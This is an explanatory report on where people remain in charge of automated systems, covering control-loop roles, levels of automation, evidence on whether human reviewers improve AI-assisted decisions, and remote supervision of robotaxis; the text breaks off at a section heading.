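# Where Humans Stay in Charge of Automated Systems, and Why

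## Control loops, human roles and what removal means

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. It usually happens piece by piece, and it does not always remove the people. Passengers ride in lifts without attendants, but airliners still carry pilots even though an autopilot does much of the flying. Engineering explains part of the difference. Laws, union contracts, liability, professional licences, moral objections and habit explain much of the rest, since any of them can keep a person at a machine that would run without one.

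The quality of the machine therefore only partly determines whether a person stays. Engineers, lawyers and soldiers use the same phrases for quite different arrangements, so we define a few terms before discussing the other factors.

### The loop and the person

A control loop is the repeating cycle in which a system senses its situation, decides, acts and senses the result. A thermostat runs one of the simplest. Its sensor reads 18 degrees, the thermostat compares that with the 20 degrees someone has set, and it switches the boiler on. It keeps checking the temperature and switches the boiler off when the reading reaches 20.

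A person is in the loop when they must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, as they would if a home boiler did not fire until somebody pressed a button. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in, like a householder who checks the boiler's display and can turn it off. Everyone is out of the loop when no person approves or watches individual actions while the system runs, as when a family goes on holiday and leaves the heating on.

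Somebody still chose the 20 degrees, and most confusion about "full automation" starts here. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how American and European law treats people in automated systems, uses the lift as its example. If the task is to move the lift to the requested floor, nobody is in the loop, because the lift no longer has an operator. If the task includes choosing the floor and deciding when to call the lift, the passenger makes most of the decisions and the machinery carries them out. Both descriptions are correct. People also design such systems, set their safety margins, insure them and inspect them. Removal therefore always means removal from a particular loop, and a building without lift attendants still needs technicians.

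Crootof and colleagues use "human in the loop" for anyone involved in a single decision made with an algorithm, including people whom the definitions above would place on the loop and people who do the job badly. They chose this broad meaning because lawmakers tend to think that way. A reader who sees the phrase in a statute or a press release can infer very little from it.

### Levels and stages of automation

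Engineers have long preferred to describe automation on a scale. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It has ten levels, starting with level 1, where the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers all the options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it before acting. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, less reliably at each level, until at level 10 it acts without involving anyone.

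A single number for a system's level of automation leaves out which parts of the task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. When parking a car, for example, a reversing camera automates only the sensing, while a beep that quickens near the wall adds some analysis. A system that picks out a suitable gap automates the decision, and one that turns the wheel automates the action. Drivers can buy these features in various combinations, and no single level describes them all.

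Parasuraman and his co-authors meant the model as a tool for choosing what to automate. Their main criteria are the human operator's workload, understanding of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary. Dividing the work into stages also makes it possible to describe an awkward arrangement that can't be seen on the ten-point scale, in which a person may keep the whole decision while the machine does all the sensing and analysis. The person then has to decide using only the machine's picture of the world.

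The levels are best treated as a way of describing an arrangement, since neither scheme predicts how well one will work. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in complex process control and found that models from human factors research (the study of how people work with equipment) were of little use for predicting performance.

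### Gates and switches

Even as a description, the scale obscures an important change between levels 5 and 6, which Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. At level 5 the system acts only if the person approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person refuses in time. Although this is only one step out of ten, it changes the kind of role the person has in causing the result.

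Baum and Laux call a person's involvement constitutive (a "gate") when the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. They call it corrective (a "switch") when the process produces a decision by default and the person can prevent, change or override it.

Removing a gate stops the process, so an owner who wants the person out has to redesign the system and perhaps ask permission. Corrective supervisors are easier to cut quietly, because a system that loses its switch runs as before until something goes wrong. An operator who watches ten machines this year can watch thirty next year with no change to how the machines run. Owners also have a strong reason to turn gates into switches, since a gate takes somebody's time on every decision.

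The same person can be a gate for one task and a switch for another. Baum and Laux imagine a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, but chooses its own route unless the driver objects. In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count such advance limits as corrective if people can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. They also count periodic review, in which somebody reads the logs and changes how the system will act next time. A company whose staff read a weekly log can thus say truthfully that people oversee its system, even though the review comes too late to prevent harm from decisions made earlier that week.

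A person can also be necessary to a process without influencing it. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case but never reads one provides no safeguard. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort arrangements by what the person's input can alter, and illustrate them with a route planner. It might show the driver one route to accept or reject (trivial monitoring), offer several routes to choose from (endpoint action), or work with the driver throughout, starting with the choice of where and when to travel (involved interaction). They favour the last for safety, because every real question put to a person reveals something about what the machine is doing. But they also find that the more the two work together, the harder it becomes to say who was responsible for the outcome.

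### Why anyone puts a person there

A person's position in an automated system does not show why the person is there. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a policymaker might have for including one, and note that several have nothing to do with accuracy. A regulator may even accept worse performance to gain something else. The list is illustrative, and they do not count how often each reason applies. It is useful for forecasting because improving the machine affects the reasons very differently.

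The obvious reason to keep a person involved is to correct the system's errors. A person may catch plain mistakes, counteract a bias the system has absorbed from its data, or notice that a sound general answer does not fit the case, as when a risk estimate assumes blood transfusions but the patient refuses them. MIDAS, the software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud, is a cautionary example. With no human involvement, it flagged people, sent them questionnaires that many never saw, charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed.

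Those two numbers are weak evidence for human review. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with, and 44% of the accusations were still false after review. The argument would also fail if the software were right nearly every time. As a result of the lawsuit that followed, however, the state committed itself to involving a person in every fraud determination. Human review, first justified by accuracy, became an obligation that would not end automatically if error rates fell.

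The interface reason also weakens as technology improves. Sometimes a clerk sits between the public and a system because hiring a clerk is cheaper than building something people can use. The resilience reason, having a person as a backup when the machine breaks down, should weaken as breakdowns become rarer. This will probably happen slowly, because the remaining failures will tend to be ones nobody planned for.

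The case for keeping a human to justify decisions is mixed. People want reasons for a prison sentence or a dismissal, and some algorithms cannot give them, though better ones might. But Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, in a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, found that the more AI took part in a legal decision, the less legitimate people thought the decision was. They also found that the origin of the data mattered far more to people than whether a human or AI made the decision, so involving a human may add less legitimacy than advocates hope.

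The other five reasons hardly depend on the machine's quality:

- Accountability means having someone to answer, legally or morally, for what happens. A system that errs once in a million cases still leaves an injured person who wants to know who will pay.
- Dignity covers the objection to having a machine settle something important about one's life. In its strong form, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. A weaker form asks only for someone who will listen and can reconsider, and better technology might meet some of that.
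- Friction is deliberate slowness. A rule that a person must approve each trade would hold back high-frequency trading, and faster machines only strengthen the case for it.
- Job protection (the "warm body" role) becomes more pressing as the machine improves, because that is when the job is in danger.
- The stand-in role is to show that somebody has done something about automation. Crootof and her co-authors suspect that many people in loops today are there for this.

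A change in the law, bargaining power or attitudes can remove any of these. For instance, a law that made the manufacturer pay for every accident would remove much of the need for an operator to blame, but more accurate software would not.

This partly explains a puzzle in Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making). He reads the empirical studies as consistently showing that human oversight does not improve performance, yet lawmakers keep requiring it. He argues that organisations use overseers to balance legal compliance, efficiency and liability against one another. If he is even partly right, proof that a machine outperforms its supervisor will often not be enough to get the supervisor removed.

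### Four end states

An end state is the arrangement that a task's automation settles into. There are four, and the first question about each is whether a person can still change what happens.

Full removal means that nobody approves or watches individual actions while the system runs, as with the lift. In remote supervision, a person oversees from a distance and usually looks after several machines. Baum and Laux give the example of an operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and intervenes when something looks wrong. A working human supervisor stays with one system and has the time, information and authority to change its results. An airline pilot, for example, flies some phases by hand and can take over from the autopilot in the rest. Under nominal oversight, a person is formally responsible but has no real chance to change the outcome, like an official who has a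 few seconds to approve each automated recommendation.

Nominal oversight is easy to mistake for effective oversight because the desk, job title and signature look the same in both. Chiodo and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. What happened when the machine was wrong is better evidence of effective oversight than the number of interventions, since a supervisor of a very good machine may rarely need to step in.

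Supervision can also become nominal without anyone deciding that it should. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A person in such a job may become what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", there to take the blame. Elish's related term, the "moral crumple zone", compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, except that here the person takes the damage and the technology stays intact. Remote supervision may also become nominal, for example when one operator oversees a thousand robots.

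### The questions to ask, in order

A sensible way to forecast which end state a system will reach is to start with what people can measure and put a price on, then consider what might override that forecast.

1. Does the person improve the result? If so, the owner has a reason to keep the person with no rule to compel it. The answer is less often yes than one might think, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.
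2. How many machines can one person cover? A supervisor shared among fifty vehicles costs each of them little and may stay for decades. A driver in every vehicle is a wage the owner would like to save.
3. Who must prove safety? If the operator has to show that the new arrangement is at least as safe as the old one, doubt keeps the person in place. If the regulator has to show that it is dangerous, the same doubt lets the person go.
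4. What do contracts, laws, licences and ethical limits require? These can bind whatever the earlier answers were, and some are much harder to shift than others. A labour agreement expires, while a statute needs a legislature to repeal it. Meaningful human control, the standard used mainly for weapons that a person must understand and be able to direct what the system does, rests on moral convictions that better engineering may never satisfy.
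5. What will the public accept? Passengers can refuse to board a machine that has passed every test, and voters can demand a new law against it. They can also stop caring, and then a requirement that looked permanent loses its defenders.

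## Whether a human supervisor improves the result

Keeping a person over an automated system improves the result only if the person notices the machine's mistakes and leaves its correct decisions alone. People are worse at both than supporters of human supervision usually assume. Supporters argue that two checks are better than one, with the machine doing the routine work and the person catching its mistakes. People do worse than this partly because of what automation does to their jobs.

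### What automation leaves people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial plants and cockpits, Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which may have little to do with one another. Usually these are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

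Taking over requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

Knowledge of the process fades in the same way. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If so, anyone who judges a supervised system by its first years will overestimate how well its later supervisors will perform.

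The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but a supervisor who must act within seconds doesn't have that time.

The owner installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check it. A computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the owner automated the task because human judgement was not good enough, it's unclear how reliable the operator's judgement of the results is.

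Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Where manual operation isn't possible, she suggested practice on simulators, though these help less with faults that nobody has foreseen. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, which is hard to justify because their operators rarely have to do anything.

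### Wandering attention and misplaced trust

Even a skilled supervisor has to pay attention. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments, published by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1950, which indicated that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

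The half-hour limit matters most for people who wait for rare events, such as plant operators and safety drivers in automated cars. A clerk who reviews a steady stream of cases has something to do every minute, so the main difficulty is more likely to be automation bias.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI's suggestion of how suspicious the image was. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, including the experienced ones.

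Seven clinical studies analysed by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show how often people defer to an AI. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In one, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of growths in the bowel with the help of a real AI tool. In 1,494 judgements the endoscopist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 540 of those (36%) the endoscopist switched to the wrong answer.

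But the endoscopists also switched when the AI was right, correcting 827 of the 1,078 mistakes on which the AI had the right answer. Overall, they reached 80% accuracy with the AI, compared with 77% on their own and 73% for the AI alone.

Trusting a machine too little can do more harm than trusting it too much. In a study of knee scans, 12 radiologists worked with a simulated AI. They deferred to it in only 21 of the 223 cases where they were right and it was wrong, but they also kept their own answer in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and it was right. A rule that discourages supervisors from trusting a machine too much may lead them to trust it too little, and vice versa.

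### People, machines and the two together

Researchers can test whether a supervisor helps by comparing the performance of the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that made this comparison, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so most of the experiments resembled the arrangement that oversight rules are written for.

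They found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If only the result mattered, it would have been better on average to use the stronger of the two alone.

An owner deciding whether to remove a supervisor needs the second comparison, especially for cases where the machine outperforms the person. In those cases, the person and machine together did worse than the machine alone by 0.54. Where the person was stronger, the two together outperformed either one alone by 0.46.

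In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

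Results also varied by type of task. Choosing among fixed options, which makes up most supervisory work, produced losses (−0.27). Tasks such as writing text or making images showed a gain (+0.19), but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Most of these experiments tested AI from before the current generation of models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the human checking of AI, points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro's team counted only the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the problem might have been going away. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, on an almost entirely new set of papers, and found the same pattern. People gained 0.53 from having the AI, but the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone.

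The newer figure deserves some caution because only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and humans checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the loss has now appeared across two generations of technology. Goldenfein's reading, that human oversight does not improve performance, seems about right on average for machines that outperform their supervisors, and wrong for weaker ones. A useful supervisor can therefore become harmful simply because the next version of the machine is better.

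### Counting corrections and mistakes

A supervisor changes the outcome only by overruling the machine. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the machine is more accurate than the person, and any answer the two agree on stands, the pair beats the machine if and only if the person's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. In the knee-scan study, the radiologists overruled the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, and accuracy fell from 80% for the AI alone to 77% for the pair.

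In four of the seven studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the pair did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and the pair did better than either alone. Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, clinicians in those four studies stuck to a wrong answer of their own between about six and eleven times as often as they abandoned a right one. This suggests that the clinicians were too reluctant to change their answers, perhaps because they had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

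An invented example shows how the balance between errors corrected and errors introduced shifts as the machine improves. A machine makes 10,000 decisions, and a person reviews them all, catching 40% of the machine's errors and wrongly overturning 1% of its correct decisions.

| | Machine wrong 2% of the time | Machine wrong 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer fixes | 80 | 8 |
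| Errors the reviewer creates | 98 | about 100 |
| Errors after review | 218 | about 112 |
| How much worse a missed error must be for review to pay | 1.2 times | 12.5 times |

The last row compares the harm of missing one of the machine's errors with the harm of overturning a correct decision. If these harms are equal, review makes things slightly worse in the first case and much worse in the second.

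More generally, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review improves the result when a missed error is more than *w*(1 − *e*) / *ce* times as bad as a wrongly overturned decision. If the two are equally bad, review helps only when the machine's error rate is above *w* / (*w* + *c*), which is 2.4% for this reviewer.

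The 1.2 and 12.5 in the table leave out the reviewer's pay. If each review costs a hundredth as much as a wrongly overturned decision, they roughly double, to 2.5 and 25.

Real reviewers may object much more readily than the invented one. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the assessments. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If every objection overturned a decision, review at those rates would improve the result only if the machine was wrong more than 18% of the time. In practice, an objection may only lead to a second look. But about a quarter of the ratings in the experiment involved planted errors, and reviewers who see an error once in 500 cases will probably be less alert.

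The reviewer's rates may change as the machine improves, since someone who comes to trust it will overturn fewer correct decisions. But to be as useful with the better machine as with the worse one, the reviewer in the table would have to cut the rate of wrong overturnings from 1% to about 0.1% while still catching 40% of the errors, which would be much rarer.

A high ratio can be reasonable. Stopping a train unnecessarily causes a delay of a few minutes, whereas missing an obstruction on the line can kill people, so even 12.5 to one is easily justified. A high ratio is harder to defend in a benefits office, where wrongful refusals and wrongful payments both do real damage. As the machine improves, human review is therefore easiest to justify where the reviewer's mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

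Owners can also change the result by choosing which decisions the reviewer sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, although its experiment did not test the reviewers. Suppose the machine in the first column sends only its 500 least certain decisions for review, and half of its 200 errors are among them. The same reviewer now fixes 40 errors and creates 4. With the better machine, 10 errors would be among the 500, and the reviewer would fix 4 and create about 5. Selecting cases this way makes review useful with the first machine and roughly neutral with the second. It can't correct errors the machine is confident in, because those never reach the reviewer.

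### When the supervisor is there to take the blame

Governments have mostly written their oversight rules without calculating whether a human supervisor improves the result. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The European Commission similarly assumed that oversight helps when it proposed the AI Act, calling it "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks.

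Green first objects that the evidence supports none of the three approaches. An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click a button. Discretion gives people real power, but they often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges have often overruled recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. "Meaningful" involvement requires officials to understand the algorithm, be able to disagree with it and not rely on it too much. Green finds that understanding the algorithm and being able to disagree with it seldom improve decisions, and that avoiding over-reliance is very hard.

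Green also cites a study that points the other way, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. His conclusion that people cannot *reliably* do this work is therefore easier to defend than a claim that they never can.

His second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because they remained free to disagree with it. The court then upheld the sentence because it would have been the same without the score. But a tool can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, and then it needs to be good enough to do so. The judge's freedom to disagree didn't show that COMPAS met either condition. It's hard to test how often oversight rules protect bad systems, because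 nobody can observe which algorithms an agency would have abandoned if it couldn't cite a human reviewer.

The same arrangement determines who takes the blame. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent man based on a facial-recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and so did the police chief, who cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked further, but his department had chosen to use the system.

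The officers were in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", with formal authority over the outcome but little influence over what made it likely. Elish also argues, in Chiodo and colleagues' summary, that blaming people in this position can keep a faulty system in use.

An organisation that expects to be sued may therefore keep a supervisor who does not improve accuracy. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing before using it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get approval after public review.

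### Better design, training and authority

The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, agrees that adding a person does not by itself make decisions better, but it often blames failures on poor implementation or the person's lack of control over the system. Operators need enough time to react, an interface that helps them step in, and the authority to overrule the system without fearing the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

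The EDPS uses England's 2020 school examinations to show why human supervisors need authority. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so its expertise made little difference.

The EDPS also wants machines to stop or call for help when they meet conditions they cannot handle, and to report their confidence level and the reasons for it. An automated welfare system, for example, should pass a claim to an official when someone's income records conflict with what they declared. But a system may fail to detect that it cannot handle a situation, or may register its uncertainty and carry on because nobody built a way for it to hand over to a person.

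These remedies have had mixed results. In the research Green reviews, training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. He also cites evidence that people do better when they must reach a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's, although the knee-scan radiologists did this and then stuck to their mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

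Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest why explanations may have failed. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants typically had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right, so they had no way to learn when to trust the AI's advice. When people received both explanations and feedback, the human–AI combination tended to beat the better of the two alone by 0.3, but with explanations and no feedback it fell short by 0.31.

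The positive estimate comes from only 24 comparisons, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Even so, the estimate is a reason not to assume that novices in a laboratory perform like supervisors with years of experience. Whether experienced supervisors do better will depend on whether they ever found out which of their overrides were mistakes.

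Giving people something to check also seems to help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed debt claims that a court might grant because the defendant had not responded. An AI assistant that cited the evidence for its answers raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by more than a quarter. This result is useful to a court that must have a human reviewer anyway. It gives an owner who is free to remove the reviewer much less reason to keep one, because it does not show that the people improved the assistant's work.

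Another option is to divide the work, giving people and the machine the parts each does better, instead of having people check the machine's whole decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that dividing the work was associated with better results, though they too warn that this does not establish the cause. People who do part of the work also keep practising that part, which partly addresses Bainbridge's concern that they lose skills they don't use.

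### Tasks that suit a supervisor

The easiest thing to check is how much time the supervisor has. Even a well-trained supervisor won't improve the result if they need ten minutes to understand a fault and have ten seconds to act. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was workable when a process could be left for several minutes while the operator found out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

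Supervisors also need information that does not come from the machine. If they see only the machine's summary, they will tend to miss whatever it missed. Campagner and colleagues find that pairing a person with a machine can improve results even when the person sometimes defers wrongly, provided the two tend to make different mistakes. A doctor who examines the patient has a separate source of evidence, and so does a programmer who runs AI-written code before approving it. An official who reads a risk score and the form it came from has much less independent evidence.

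Supervisors can learn when to overrule a system only if they get clear feedback soon enough. A weather forecaster who overrules a model finds out the next day whether that was right, but a judge who detains a defendant against an algorithm's advice never learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble. A judge with a bad habit of overruling the algorithm can therefore keep it for a whole career.

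Finally, a supervisor has to be able to recognise the machine's errors. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a good automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Omissions may be harder to spot than inventions. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of the planted false positives but only 40% of the false negatives. Errors were probably also easier to recognise in the bird photographs than in the hotel reviews. Someone who knows birds can see from the picture that the machine has named the wrong one, but a well-written fake review looks much like a real one.

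## How many machines one person can supervise: driverless cars and AI agents

Owners who have to keep a human supervisor can cut the cost by having one person supervise many machines. Robotaxi companies, for example, began with a safety driver in every car, and several now run cars with nobody at the wheel, supported by office staff who may be thousands of miles away.

### The safety driver

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car and takes over when it makes a mistake. People are poorly suited to this job because the car may drive well for hours and then leave the driver only a second or two to notice an error and correct it.

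On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to classify her as something to avoid, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, did not see her in time. There was evidence that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, although she said she had been checking the system's display.

Uber had originally put two people in each test car, but cut this to one some months before the crash. Federal investigators faulted the company's software and organisation as well as the driver. Prosecutors nonetheless brought no charges against Uber, which resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, which makes her a clear example of someone in a moral crumple zone.

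One crash can't show how often safety drivers fail. The rate is hard to measure because nobody knows for certain which of their interventions prevented a crash, which also makes it hard to decide when to remove them. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* points out that a car's record with a safety driver doesn't necessarily predict its record without one. Human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so a company must remove safety drivers from a large fleet before it can prove that its cars do better. As of October 2026, all of Tesla's robotaxis in California still had safety drivers.

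### What remote staff can and cannot do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six makers of self-driving cars and vans described much the same job in their replies. Staff give the vehicle information or advice, and the software does the driving.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave the fullest account. When one of its cars encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of remote staff. The next free person with the right certificate looks at the scene, answers and returns to the pool, typically after a few seconds. Some questions are simple, such as whether the last passenger left the car dirty, while for harder ones the person may suggest a path around an obstacle. A senior US-based team handles collisions, police officers and towing.

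No one at Waymo watches a particular car. The software drives without human involvement nearly all of the time, and remote staff help when a car sends a request. They are therefore a poor substitute for a safety driver in one respect, because the car does not request help when its software makes a mistake it fails to detect.

They also cannot prevent a collision, because the signal takes time to arrive and the person then has to understand the scene. Waymo's letter gives a typical one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for its centres in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found average delays of between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds across the companies that gave figures. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody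 has established a comparable limit for remote advice, but delay matters less when the car has stopped to wait for the advice.

Tesla lets its remote staff do more. As a last resort, they can drive a car at up to 10 mph if it has stopped or is moving at no more than 2 mph. Tesla then doesn't have to send someone to move a stranded car, but remote driving brings back the ordinary risks of a human driver, who now sees the road through cameras and with a delay. By June 2026 Tesla had reported 17 robotaxi incidents to the federal safety regulator, including two in which remote employees crashed the car at low speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk’s self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026).

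The companies told Markey that their software would refuse dangerous advice. His office doubts this because federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. The companies' claim can hold in some cases, since software can reject a suggested path if its sensors show a cyclist there. But if the car asked for help because it could not interpret a scene, it has little basis for checking the answer.

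### The staffing calculation

Suppose each car needs help once an hour, and helping it takes a person three minutes. If the company keeps its remote staff busy 70% of the time, each of them has 42 minutes an hour to help and can cover 14 cars. If better software means cars need help only a tenth as often, the same person can cover 140.

One person can supervise 60*u* / (*rm*) cars, where *u* is the share of time the person is busy, *r* is the number of requests per car per hour, and *m* is the number of minutes each request takes. Halving either *r* or *m* doubles the number of cars.

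The savings from assigning more cars to each person shrink quickly, however. If a driver or remote worker costs $30 an hour, a driver in every car costs $30 per car per hour, one person for 14 cars costs $2.14, and one person for 140 cars costs 21 cents. Taking the driver out saves nearly $28. Improving the software so that cars need help a tenth as often saves less than $2 more, and removing the remote workers altogether saves only another 21 cents. Because that is so little to pay for someone who can rescue a stuck car, remote supervision may last a long time even where no law requires it.

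Of the seven companies, only Waymo gave a number of remote staff in its letter. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reported about 70 on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars, though some of the cars will have been parked or charging. Waymo treats the ratio itself as confidential. The fleet was providing over 400,000 rides a week, which works out at less than two minutes of remote staff time per ride. These figures exclude mechanics, depot workers and the crews who fetch stranded cars.

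These numbers rule out the idea that people secretly drive Waymo's cars from a distance, but they don't show how often the cars need help. If all 3,000 cars were on the road and the staff were busy 70% of the time, each car would get about one minute of help an hour on average. That could be one three-minute answer every three hours or six ten-second answers every hour. A car that needs six answers an hour depends on people much more, but the staffing ratio is the same in both cases. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in, and that he has since urged federal safety officials to investigate.

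The companies say that their cars need less help than they used to. Waymo reports a fall in requests per mile but gives no figures. Motional, another robotaxi developer, says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. This shows that its cars got better at steering around such obstacles, but the share of one kind of request can fall without the total falling.

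Waymo's ratio may also have changed since February, because the company has grown quickly. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September.

Its rivals have far smaller fleets. Tesla had 59 robotaxis in June 2026, some of which carried a safety monitor. Zoox, which Amazon backs, had about 100 vehicles in August, according to Business Standard's *Zoox vs Tesla*. Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so the company could not put a conventional safety driver in one.

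A regulator could also set the ratio. According to Human Progress, a website that tracks improvements in living standards, China long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but has since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, the remote operator in the example above would cost $10 per car per hour, and better software would not lower that cost.

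### When many cars ask at once

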